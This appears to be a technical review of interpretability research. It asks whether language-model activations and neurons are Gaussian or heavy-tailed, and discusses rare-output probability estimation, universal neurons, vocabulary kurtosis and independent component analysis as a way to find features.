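The shape also varies by location within the model. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) plotted activations of Llama-3-8B at three depths, on web text from the C4 dataset. The vectors entering the attention modules and MLPs had Gaussian-like histograms. The intermediate states within these modules looked more like Laplace distributions, with a sharper peak at zero and longer tails. *Expected Attention* (2025) compared several newer models and also found that the vectors entering MLPs were roughly Gaussian with a few heavy-tailed outliers, as were the queries that attention heads use to decide which tokens to attend to.

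Normalization could explain part of the difference between these results and the earlier ones. Llama models normalize each vector before it enters a module, which removes most of the variation in vector length across tokens. The fits to Pythia and GPT-2 used the residual stream, where that variation remains. The same activations could therefore look logistic before normalization and nearly Gaussian after it.

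Liu and colleagues do not try to explain the shapes, but they point out that multiplying a Gaussian vector by an independent Gaussian matrix gives a generalized Laplace distribution. The weights are fairly close to Gaussian, as this account assumes. *WaterSIC* (2026) compared the weight matrices of Llama-2-7B with the best-fitting Gaussian and Laplace distributions. The matrices that produce queries and keys departed most from a Gaussian, and even their tails were only slightly heavier than Gaussian tails.

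The arithmetic, however, makes this a poor explanation of the Laplace shape. For a given input vector, every output is Gaussian, with a variance proportional to the vector's squared length. If the m coordinates of the input are independent Gaussians of equal variance, the outputs have an excess kurtosis of

6/m.

With two coordinates, this is exactly a Laplace distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of 3. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 0.0015, because random vectors with that many coordinates all have nearly the same length. Multiplication by a matrix could produce a noticeable tail only if a few directions accounted for most of the variance.

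A different kind of multiplication is a more likely cause in the MLP. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each entry of the intermediate state is the product of two projections of the input, one of which first passes through SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The product of two independent Gaussians with mean zero has a kurtosis of 3 × 3 = 9, because the average fourth power of the product is the product of the average fourth powers, and likewise for the squares. With SiLU applied to one of two independent standard Gaussians, the kurtosis of the product is about 22. The projections in a real model are neither exactly Gaussian nor independent, but the calculation shows that a gated MLP can turn Gaussian inputs into outputs with heavier tails than a Laplace distribution.

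Attention can have a similar effect through averaging. The output of an attention head is a weighted average of vectors from other tokens. If a head puts all its weight on one token, the output keeps that vector's full variance. If it spreads its weight evenly over ten independent vectors, the variance falls to a tenth. If half the outputs are of each kind and all the vectors are Gaussian, the pooled kurtosis is 5.0. Neither mechanism rules out sparse features inside the modules, but both would produce heavy tails without them.

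Liu and colleagues used the concentration of values around zero to speed up models. Their method, TEAL, sets the smallest activations to zero so that the computer can skip the corresponding weights. In Llama-3-8B, removing 40% of the activations raised the perplexity on a standard test from 5.87 to 6.21, and removing 50% raised it to 6.67. They call this "activation sparsity", which is easy to confuse with feature sparsity. But a model's tolerance of this pruning isn't evidence that its features are usually inactive, because even purely Gaussian activations would lose little. The half of the values closest to zero contributes only 7% of the total squared size in a Gaussian distribution, and 3% in a Laplace distribution.

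### Similar histograms, different tails

Whether a Gaussian describes activations well enough depends on the use. *Expected Attention* saves memory by treating future queries as Gaussian to predict which stored tokens a model will need. This prediction depends mostly on typical values, so a histogram that looks roughly Gaussian may be sufficient.

Common measures of fit also depend mostly on typical values. *Learning from Students* and *WaterSIC* both use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two distributions' cumulative probabilities. This gap is less than one percentage point for a Gaussian and a suitably scaled logistic distribution, yet a value more than six standard deviations from the mean is about 19,000 times as likely under the logistic.

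The central limit theorem is also least reliable in the far tail. The sum of ten independent Laplace variables of equal variance has a kurtosis of 3.3, and its histogram looks like a bell curve, but the sum exceeds six standard deviations about 300 times as often as a Gaussian would. A few million activations may be enough to establish the shape of the centre, but events this rare appear in them only a handful of times or not at all, so the shape of the far tail has to be assumed.

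### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Some safety questions depend on that assumption. A developer may want to know how often a model will produce an output so harmful that even one instance in a billion is too many. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate the probability, over a given distribution of inputs, that a particular token receives the highest logit, the score a model uses to rank possible next tokens.

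They used transformers with one, two and four layers, each with a residual stream of 512 coordinates. They sampled text from eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, Python code tokens and English words, drawing each token independently. For most combinations of model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs, or about 4.3 billion. The methods they tested could use only about 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536, too few to observe most of these outputs.

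One group of methods searches for inputs that trigger the target token, then corrects its estimate for that search. The other extrapolates from activations on ordinary inputs, so it needs no examples of the rare output. The simplest extrapolation method records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input, fits a Gaussian to these gaps, and computes the probability that the gap is zero or less.

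Their main extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, makes a weaker assumption about shape but relies on independence. It works on the last activation vector before the logits, as follows:

1. It collects n activation vectors and whitens them, which means that it rescales and rotates them so that every direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
2. It finds the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target token, and takes its direction as the most relevant one.
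3. It splits every whitened vector into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
4. It combines the a of each vector with the b of every other, which turns n real vectors into n² artificial ones, and counts the fraction that would produce the target token.

With 65,536 real vectors, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion. (The method counts them by sorting, without constructing each one.)

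The recombination is valid only if a and b are independent, and whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated variables are independent if they are jointly Gaussian, but heavy-tailed ones need not be. For example, if all the coordinates of a vector share one random variance V, they are uncorrelated because the sign of one doesn't help predict the sign of another, but they are still dependent because they all tend to be large in magnitude when V is large. Recombination removes this dependence by pairing the a of one token with the b of another.

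Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. A tenfold underestimate costs 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate 1.4. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a simple formula fitted to the true probabilities. The average losses over the eight distributions were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
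| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Better of two search methods | 1.37 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The Gaussian method was hardly better than giving every token the same estimate, even with parameters tuned to the true answers. The tails may not be the only reason, since the gap between one logit and the maximum of 48,261 others need not be Gaussian even if the activations are. Recombination did better than the Gaussian method but worse than searching. Using many more samples improved it only up to a point, and Wu and Hilton attribute this limit to the false assumption of independence.

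### Testing the assumed tail

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined the same models and inputs and found that recombination usually overestimates the rarest probabilities. A shared variance could produce this error. The model outputs the target token only when that token has the highest logit. In real activations, a large a would tend to come with a large b, which may favour competing tokens. Recombination can pair the large a with a small b, so the target has the highest logit too often.

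Their own method replaces recombination with an explicit assumption about the distribution of activations. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors and scores each by how close the target token is to having the highest logit. It discards roughly the lowest-scoring 60%, replaces them with copies of the rest, and moves the copies at random, accepting moves in proportion to how plausible they are under the assumed distribution. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the target token has the highest logit. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. Since each round keeps about 40%, it takes about 23 rounds to reach a probability of one in a billion.

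By default, they assume that the whitened coordinates are independent and that each follows a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Under a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, the Student-t method clearly beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. Recombination did better when underestimates were penalized more heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates.

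To see how much the assumed tail matters, they varied the degrees of freedom on three input distributions in the two-layer model. They used 12 target tokens for each distribution and ran the method once per token, counting an estimate as a severe failure if it was at least a thousand times too low. On the hexadecimal inputs, the results were:

| Degrees of freedom | Severe underestimates | Standard deviation of each coordinate at scale 1 |
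|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 1.73 |
| 5 | 8% | 1.29 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.12 |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | 92% | 1 |

The number of failures thus rose from 0 to 11 of the 12 tokens. The choice made little difference on the other two distributions, Python tokens ending in a colon and English words. Errors in estimating the true probabilities cannot explain the failures, because even at one in a billion, where the reference count is based on about four occurrences, the standard error is only 48%. Parulekar and Liu also checked that the random moves explored the space adequately, and concluded that the assumed distribution was the more likely source of the errors.

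The table's last column suggests that the comparison may have changed the distribution's spread as well as its tail. The algorithm that Parulekar and Liu describe fixes the Student-t distribution's scale at 1, which gives a variance of ν/(ν − 2). If they kept that scale while varying ν, fewer degrees of freedom made the distribution wider as well as heavier-tailed, although whitened activations have a standard deviation of 1. Spread alone can have a large effect, since raising a Gaussian's standard deviation from 1 to 1.29 makes a value above 6 about 1,700 times as likely, more than the thousandfold error that defines a severe failure. A Gaussian with a larger variance would be the natural control. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the standard Gaussian assumption fails on these inputs, but less clear evidence that the shape of the tail is the reason.

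In a second test, they kept 5 degrees of freedom but replaced the independent coordinates with a joint Student-t distribution, in which all coordinates share one random variance. Severe failures on the hexadecimal inputs fell from 8% to 0%, and the other two distributions stayed at 0%. This is only weak support for a shared variance, because with 12 tokens the drop is from one failure to none. The result is what we would expect if the vectors varied in overall length, which is plausible because the method uses activations from before the final normalization.

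Neither test supports sparse features as the cause of the tails. A Student-t distribution describes values that are nonzero on every input and seldom close to zero, and its joint version is the scale mixture that vectors of different lengths would produce. Neither test compared the Student-t with a distribution in which most directions are inactive most of the time. The argument for sparsity also assumes that most topics are absent from most text, but the clearest heavy-tail effect appeared on strings of random hexadecimal characters, which have no topics.

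## Heavy-tailed and Gaussian neurons

Neurons allow a more direct test than the coordinates of the residual stream. A neuron's pre-activation is

z = w·x + b,

where x is the normalized residual-stream vector, w is the neuron's vector of input weights and b is a constant called the bias. Apart from the bias, z is the activation along a direction that the model learned during training. If that direction follows one sparse feature, z should be heavy-tailed over tokens. If it mixes many features, z should look Gaussian, because no single contribution dominates the sum. Differences in vector length can't explain a heavy tail here, because normalization removes most of them before the vectors enter the MLP.

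### Before and after the nonlinearity

The test has to use pre-activations because the nonlinear function changes the kurtosis. If z is exactly Gaussian with mean zero, a ReLU sets half of its values to zero and raises the kurtosis from 3 to 5.4. GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2, raises the kurtosis of a standard Gaussian to about 6.1. The size of the effect depends on the mean of z, which the bias shifts:

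| Mean of a Gaussian pre-activation | Share of tokens above zero | Kurtosis before ReLU | Kurtosis after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above zero | 84% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Zero | 50% | 3 | 5.4 |
| One standard deviation below zero | 16% | 3 | 23 |
| Two standard deviations below zero | 2.3% | 3 | 190 |

All four neurons have equally Gaussian inputs. The bias does not change the kurtosis of z, since adding a constant shifts the distribution without altering its shape.

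The pre-activation can be misleading too, because it can look Gaussian even when the neuron responds almost exclusively to one very rare feature. Suppose that a feature occurs on one token in 100,000 and adds eight standard deviations to a Gaussian background. The kurtosis of z is then 3.04. If the bias places the ReLU's threshold six standard deviations above the background's mean, the neuron fires on nearly every token with the feature and on only about one in a billion of the others.

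### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of neuron distributions in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They tested whether models trained from different random starting weights develop the same neurons. They suspected that neurons that recur across models are more likely to be monosemantic, meaning they respond to a single concept.

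They used five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seed, and ran them on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. For each neuron in one copy, they computed its correlation with every neuron in the other four, using activations after the nonlinearity. They then repeated this with random mixtures of neurons in place of single ones, to see how well a neuron could match by chance if the axes had no special meaning. The neuron's score is

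excess correlation = average over the other four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture).

They called a neuron universal if this score exceeded 0.5, though they acknowledged that there is no principled threshold. Only 1,253 of the model's 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

The pre-activations of universal neurons had very high skewness and kurtosis compared with those of other neurons in the same layer. Universal neurons' pre-activations were usually negative and occasionally very positive. The other neurons' pre-activations usually had a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a Gaussian. Universal neurons also had large negative biases, which made them fire less often, but the biases can't account for the difference in the distributions' shape.

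Many universal neurons responded to properties we would expect to be sparse. The most common kind fired on a particular word or part of a word. Others fired on a single letter and on tokens beginning with it, and 18 of the 26 letters had at least one such neuron. There were also neurons for medical text, places in Canada and tokens that follow a comma. If 5% of tokens follow a comma, an on/off neuron for this property would have a kurtosis of about 18.

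Universality and sparsity are associated but not equivalent. Some universal neurons varied with a token's position in the text rather than responding to a rare event. A pre-activation that rose steadily from the first position to the last would have a kurtosis of only 1.8.

### What the universal neurons show

The result fits the 2023 remark by Elhage and colleagues. Neurons that track a recognizable property of the text usually have heavy-tailed activation distributions, as expected if the property is sparse. Unlike sparse autoencoder latents, these neurons came from ordinary training without a penalty on activity.

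But Gurnee and colleagues selected neurons that recurred across models, not neurons that had a single meaning. They interpreted these universal neurons by hand and with automated tests, and found that most had a clear meaning. This doesn't show how many other heavy-tailed neurons have one. A neuron may also recur without having a single meaning. Many universal neurons seemed to duplicate others in the same model, yet few had nearly identical weights. The researchers suggest that such neurons may share a common feature but also respond to different sets of rarer features, which would hardly affect the correlation between the neurons.

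The score may also favour sparse features. If a property accounts for much of the variance in a layer, random mixtures of neurons will correlate with it fairly well, which raises the baseline and lowers the score. A rare feature confined to one neuron contributes little to a random mixture, so its baseline stays low. Some neurons for common properties could therefore recur in every model and still score below the threshold.

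The Gaussian majority is harder to interpret, because a kurtosis near 3 is consistent both with a mixture of many sparse features and with features that are not sparse at all. The word "usually" also allows for exceptions. If 5% of the non-universal neurons were heavy-tailed, there would be nearly 4,900 of them, almost four times the number of universal neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are not the right unit for analysing most of a network's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on a test of subject-verb agreement, roughly the number of units that sparse autoencoders needed. This kind of sparsity differs from sparse activation, since a task can depend on few neurons even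 if each is active on most text.

### Larger models

GPT-2 medium has about 400 million parameters, so its neurons may not be typical of larger models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the comparison to language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They also compared models from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, instead of copies of one model. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated partner over about 10 million tokens. This criterion is looser than an excess correlation of 0.5 because it sets no minimum correlation.

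The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons would have about 10 times as many shared ones, but their proportion of the total would fall by almost 80%. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

The mean excess kurtosis of the pre-activations also rose with model size for shared neurons but stayed near zero for the others, in both Pythia and the OpenCLIP vision models. The contrast seen in GPT-2 is therefore present in larger models too, and may be stronger in them.

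Dravid and colleagues attribute this to competition between features for a limited number of neurons. In their theory, more of the important features have their own neuron in larger models, but the number of features that remain mixed grows faster. A neuron becomes reliably shared only if one feature contributes more variance to it than the interference from all the others combined. If that interference is roughly Gaussian, the formula for sums implies that the neuron's excess kurtosis would be at least a quarter of the feature's.

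However, the rise in kurtosis could also come from features firing less often, without shared neurons becoming purer. Raising the main feature's share of the variance from 50% to 71% would double a neuron's excess kurtosis, but so would halving the feature's firing rate at the same share. Dravid and colleagues found that shared neurons in larger models specialize more in domains such as code and mathematics, so their features may be rarer.

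### Non-Gaussian neurons for common properties

Some of the least Gaussian neurons don't seem to follow rare features. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) ranked neurons by the Wasserstein distance between their pre-activations and a Gaussian, after rescaling both to a variance of 1. This is the average distance the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

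This distance and kurtosis pick out different neurons. A variable that takes two opposite values equally often has a Wasserstein distance of about 0.54 from a Gaussian, but a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible. If a feature instead adds ten standard deviations to a Gaussian background on one token in a thousand, the kurtosis is about 11, but the distance is only about 0.04.

The neurons with the largest distances often had several peaks among their negative values, where many researchers had assumed little happens. A ReLU would set these values to zero, but smoother functions such as GELU let some of the signal through. These neurons also gave widely separated outputs for similar inputs, which is why Kong and colleagues call them entangled.

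To test whether the negative values matter, they set them to zero in the least Gaussian 1% of neurons in each layer and left the positive values alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, this worsened predictions as much as doing the same to about 35% of the most Gaussian neurons. Accuracy on two grammar tests fell sharply, but not when they altered the Gaussian neurons. On eight tests of other abilities, altering the Gaussian neurons raised errors more, by about 11 percentage points compared with 4 for the non-Gaussian ones.

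The damage to prediction was greatest on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles. These are among the most common tokens in English, so the properties involved are probably not sparse. Kong and colleagues' results are thus a counterexample to the idea that any departure from a Gaussian indicates a rare feature. Nearly Gaussian neurons also matter, since altering many of them did more damage outside grammar.

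### Gaussian within each class

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Haider, Rizwan and colleagues report results that seem to contradict the findings on universal neurons. They sorted texts into classes, such as the four topics of a news dataset, and found that activations within each class were close to Gaussian. Across five datasets, the average kurtosis ranged from 3.0 to 3.9 in GPT-2 and from 3.2 to 4.0 in Llama-3.2-3B. On the news dataset, it fell from 3.9 in GPT-2's first layer to 3.2 in its last.

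The "neurons" in the paper's title are coordinates of the residual stream, most of which should look nearly Gaussian because they mix many features. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify texts and recorded activations at only one token per text, where the model predicts the class. The distributions therefore show how a neuron's activation varies between texts at that position, not how it varies over ordinary tokens.

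An average kurtosis can also hide exceptions. If 1% of the coordinates had a kurtosis of 23 and the rest were exactly Gaussian, the average would be 3.2. Their other test counted a distribution as practically normal if its cumulative probabilities stayed within 10 percentage points of a Gaussian's. Nearly all the coordinates passed, but a Laplace distribution would too, since its largest gap from a Gaussian is about 6 points.

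Even taken at face value, Gaussian activations within each class are compatible with heavy tails over all text. If every class has the same spread, the activation is the sum of the class mean and independent Gaussian noise. The formula for sums then gives

excess kurtosis over all text = s² × (excess kurtosis of the class means),

where s is the share of the variance that comes from differences between class means. With two classes, the class mean behaves like an on/off feature. The kurtosis over all text depends on how common the rarer class is and on how far apart the means are, measured in standard deviations of the noise:

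| Share of texts in the rarer class | Means 5 apart | Means 10 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 7% | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 6.7 | 26.5 |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 11.2 |

The activations within each class are exactly Gaussian in every row, but the overall kurtosis ranges from about 1 to more than 26. A class with a very different mean produces heavy tails if it is rare and light tails if it is common. A class can be so rare that it has little effect on the overall kurtosis.

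A heavy tail of this kind could not have shown up in the news dataset. Sorting the articles by topic removes the variation that a feature for the topic would produce. Even over the whole dataset, a coordinate that detected sports articles perfectly would have a kurtosis below 3, because each topic accounts for about a quarter of the articles. On ordinary text, where sports articles might be 1% of the total, the same coordinate could be strongly heavy-tailed.

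Haider and colleagues also found that the class means differed, and they used this to remove a class from the model's predictions. In half of GPT-2's coordinates, they set only the values within 2.5 standard deviations of the class mean to zero. On the news dataset, this lowered accuracy by 85 percentage points on the chosen class and by 6 on the others. Setting the same coordinates to zero on every text lowered accuracy by 87 and 16 points, respectively. Moderate values therefore carry information about the class.

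### Kurtosis over the vocabulary

Some papers compute a neuron's kurtosis from its output weights instead of its activations. These weights form the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires. Multiplying this vector by the model's output matrix gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, which shows how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score as the next token. The kurtosis of these numbers is called the neuron's vocabulary kurtosis.

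Vocabulary kurtosis measures how selective a neuron's effects are, whereas the kurtosis of its pre-activations concerns when it responds. For example, a neuron that promotes 100 of GPT-2's 50,257 vocabulary tokens equally, and affects no others, has a vocabulary kurtosis of about 500, whether it fires on half of all tokens or one in a million. Another neuron could fire rarely but affect the whole vocabulary when it does.

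Gurnee and colleagues used vocabulary kurtosis to classify neurons by their effects. One neuron in GPT-2 medium promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, mostly years, and has a high vocabulary kurtosis. Another suppresses tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and has a high vocabulary kurtosis and negative skewness. Neurons that promote tokens became more common after the middle of the model, but neurons that suppress tokens outnumbered them at the very end. Nearly all the universal neurons in later layers promoted or suppressed a particular set of tokens, or divided the vocabulary into two large groups. The two kinds of selectivity therefore often occur together in these neurons, though a neuron that splits the vocabulary in half need not have a high vocabulary kurtosis.

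*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* proposes high vocabulary kurtosis as a sign that a neuron has a single meaning. It compares neurons that earlier researchers had linked to specific concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. This evidence is partly circular, because the concept neurons were known for coherent patterns in their effects on the vocabulary.

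High vocabulary kurtosis is learned. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the median excess vocabulary kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, mostly in the middle and final layers. However, a direction can also have high vocabulary kurtosis without representing a concept, because tokens that rarely appear in the training data can have extremely long output vectors, and any direction pointing towards one of them will have high kurtosis. The paper's method excludes these tokens.

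The paper also suggests that a neuron with low vocabulary kurtosis may combine several selective directions. It searches near the neuron's weight vector for directions with high vocabulary kurtosis. When the researchers removed one such direction from the input weights, the neuron's response to matching text fell almost to zero, while its response to other text barely changed. Low kurtosis in the weights, as in activations, therefore does not rule out selective parts. The search does not measure how often text activates these parts.

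*CRANE* (2026) computes the kurtosis of a neuron's relevance to the model's output over many inputs in one language. It then compares the kurtosis between languages to find neurons that a particular language depends on. Relevance scores reflect both how strongly a neuron fires and how much the output depends on it, so they can be heavy-tailed even if the neuron's pre-activations are Gaussian.

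## Finding features by looking for non-Gaussian directions

If sparse features are heavy-tailed and mixtures of many features are nearly Gaussian, the least Gaussian directions in a model's activations should be its features. This converse of the original claim may be more useful, because it offers a way to find features without knowing in advance what they represent. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues make this argument in an appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

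Independent component analysis (ICA) is a much older method that searches for non-Gaussian directions. It assumes that the data have the form

x = As + μ,

where s is a list of independent variables called sources, A is a fixed matrix that mixes them, and μ is the mean. Only x is observable. If a model's features were independent, and there were no more of them than coordinates, they would be the sources and the columns of A would be their directions.

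### Centring, whitening and rotation

ICA first centres the data by subtracting the mean of each coordinate. It then whitens them, as Wu and Hilton's recombination method does, to equalize the variances and remove correlations. If the sources are scaled to have variance 1, the whitened data are

z = Qs,

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Whitening thus reduces the problem from finding an arbitrary matrix to finding a rotation.

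Correlations cannot help with this last step, because whitened data stay white under any rotation. If the data are Gaussian, no other statistic can help either. The probability density of a whitened Gaussian vector is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), which depends only on the vector's length, so rotating the data leaves their distribution unchanged. Forré (2026) explains in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that rotating Gaussian sources gives another set of independent Gaussian sources that fits the data equally well.

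The same ambiguity affects any two Gaussian sources in a larger set, since rotating them into each other changes nothing observable. A single Gaussian source doesn't cause this ambiguity because, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out, there is no second one to rotate it into. ICA therefore allows at most one Gaussian source. According to *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* (Auddy and Yuan, 2023), the data then determine the sources except for their order, sign and scale.

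The search for the rotation is easiest to follow with two sources. Suppose that both are on/off features active on 1% of tokens, so that each has an excess kurtosis of 95. After whitening, their directions are perpendicular. Along a direction at an angle θ from the first, the two features account for shares cos²θ and sin²θ of the variance. The formula for sums of independent features then gives

excess kurtosis = 95 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

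This is 95 along either feature and half as much at 45 degrees, where the two contribute equally. If the second source is Gaussian, only the first term remains:

| Angle from the first source | Both sources sparse | Second source Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 95 | 95 |
| 15° | 83 | 83 |
| 30° | 59 | 53 |
| 45° | 47.5 | 24 |
| 60° | 59 | 6 |
| 90° | 95 | 0 |

Forré proves that, for any number of independent sources, the absolute value of the excess kurtosis is highest along a single source and never along a mixture, unless every source has an excess kurtosis of zero.

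FastICA, a popular algorithm, starts from a random direction w and repeatedly replaces it with

(average of z(w·z)³) − 3w,

rescaled to length one. Tokens with large activations along w dominate the average and pull the direction towards themselves. In the example with two equally sparse features, each step simply cubes their weights. Starting from weights of 0.8 and 0.6, which is 37 degrees from the first feature, the angle falls to 23 degrees after one step, 4 after two and 0.02 after three.

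Kurtosis is one measure of non-Gaussianity, but it misses non-Gaussian sources whose kurtosis is 3. Many implementations use the average of log cosh(y) instead. For large |y|, log cosh(y) grows like |y| rather than y⁴, so a few extreme tokens have less influence on the result.

### Word embeddings and an early baseline

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied ICA to word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. The resulting axes were far more non-Gaussian than those of principal component analysis (PCA), which picks directions by variance. Many of the ICA axes also had a clear meaning. For example, the vector for "ferrari" had large values on one axis for cars and another for Italian words.

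They also fitted ICA separately to embeddings of seven languages, with 50,000 words each. The ICA axes matched well across languages, while PCA axes matched less well under the same procedure. Separate fits would be unlikely to agree if the axes were accidents of the data. However, each word counts once in these distributions, so they do not show how often a feature would fire in text.

ICA had less success as a tool for language models. Cunningham and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with several baselines, including ICA, PCA and random directions. They scored a direction by asking a language model to describe the text that activates it and testing how well the description predicted its activations elsewhere. ICA was the best of the baselines. The autoencoders scored much higher than ICA in early layers, but about the same in layer 4. One of the researchers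 said in a reply under *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the post that announced the paper, that they had used a slow implementation of ICA and 10 to 50 times fewer examples than for the autoencoders.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents of their autoencoders were more interpretable when their activations had heavier tails. The correlation between interpretability and kurtosis was 0.24 according to the text and 0.15 according to the table beside it. For skewness it was about 0.2. Kurtosis therefore predicted little of the variation in interpretability scores. The latents were already sparse, though, so the comparison left out most of the nearly Gaussian directions.

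### ICA Lens

In *ICA Lens* (June 2026), Liu and Han argued that researchers had underestimated ICA because standard implementations often fail on language-model activations. They fitted ICA separately to each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, three small open models. For each layer they collected a million residual-stream vectors from random positions in Pile-10k, a small sample of the Pile, with documents cut off at 1,024 tokens.

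Before centring, they scaled every vector to length one. Some tokens have far longer vectors than others, and without this scaling they would dominate the variances and correlations used in whitening. They could also make the data heavy-tailed along every direction, regardless of the features. If one token in 1,000 had a vector 30 times as long as the rest, otherwise Gaussian data would have a kurtosis of about 675 along any direction.

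Scaling the vectors made the algorithm more reliable but discarded any information in their lengths. With a million vectors, the algorithm converged on 8 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, up from 2. The count rose to 10 when Liu and Han also accepted layers in which 95% of the components had settled. For layers that still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again, so some layers have fewer components than coordinates.

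They used excess kurtosis to compare how non-Gaussian three kinds of direction were. Random directions were close to Gaussian in every model. The decoder directions of public sparse autoencoders (the vector that each latent contributes to the reconstruction) were clearly heavier-tailed, and the ICA directions were the most non-Gaussian. On their project page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, they write slightly more cautiously that ICA directions "typically exceed" the autoencoders'.

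The comparison appears only as a plot, but a table of 150 randomly chosen components shows roughly how large the effect is. Their median excess kurtosis was about 24 in GPT-2 Small, 17 in Gemma and 22 in Qwen. A direction would have an excess kurtosis of 22 if 27% of its variance came from one feature that fires on 1% of tokens with a Gaussian amplitude, and the rest were Gaussian.

All but one of the 150 directions had positive excess kurtosis. FastICA can also find light-tailed directions, so the method did not guarantee this result. The finding supports the intuition of Elhage and colleagues that features are more often heavy-tailed than Gaussian. It also shows that superposition does not hide all the heavy tails in these models, although dense packing could in principle do so.

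The ranking of ICA above sparse autoencoders is less informative. ICA is designed to find non-Gaussian directions, so it should do well on a measure of non-Gaussianity. The choice of directions also favours ICA. Each ICA component has a reading direction, onto which a vector is projected to measure the component, and a writing direction, along which the component contributes to the vector. Liu and Han used reading directions for ICA but decoder directions, which are writing directions, for the autoencoders. A projection onto a writing direction includes interference from every feature that overlaps with it. The autoencoders' latents would presumably have much higher kurtosis than these projections, because the encoder suppresses interference.

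It is more interesting that decoder directions are heavy-tailed at all, because autoencoder training does not reward kurtosis. But it does reward sparse latents, so the heavy tails are not independent evidence that the underlying features are sparse.

### What people saw in the components

Non-Gaussian directions don't necessarily mean anything, so Liu and Han tried to interpret a sample of 50 components from each model. Because a component's sign is arbitrary, they examined the side with the strongest activation. Annotators read the text that activated that side most, proposed a label, and tested it on new sentences.

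One GPT-2 component, labelled "after", scored 22 standard deviations from the mean on the word "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework". Replacing "after" with "when" lowered the score to about 1. Another component responded to the language of video games. It scored 21 on "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up", but only 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

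The annotators labeled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert wrote new sentences to test those 127 labels and judged 121 of them supported and 6 partly supported. Most of the labels were narrow. About two-thirds of the components responded to a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as a letter, and the rest responded to things such as citations, reproductive health or the repetition of an earlier heading.

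The same table allows a comparison of kurtosis with interpretability:

| Excess kurtosis | Components | High confidence | Medium or low confidence | No clear meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or below | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Above 1.2 | 140 | 126 | 12 | 2 |

Nearly Gaussian components were thus much harder to interpret, a far clearer pattern than the weak correlation among autoencoder latents. Some of these components may be noise. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024), which applied ICA to Llama 3 70B, points out that the method returns components of pure noise when there are fewer true sources than components.

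The audit has two weaknesses as a test of the converse claim. The annotators could see each component's kurtosis, which might have influenced their confidence. They also did not label random directions or autoencoder latents by the same procedure, so the 85% share of high-confidence labels cannot establish that ICA's directions are more interpretable than others. Cunningham and colleagues included random directions in their automated comparison, and ICA scored higher than those.

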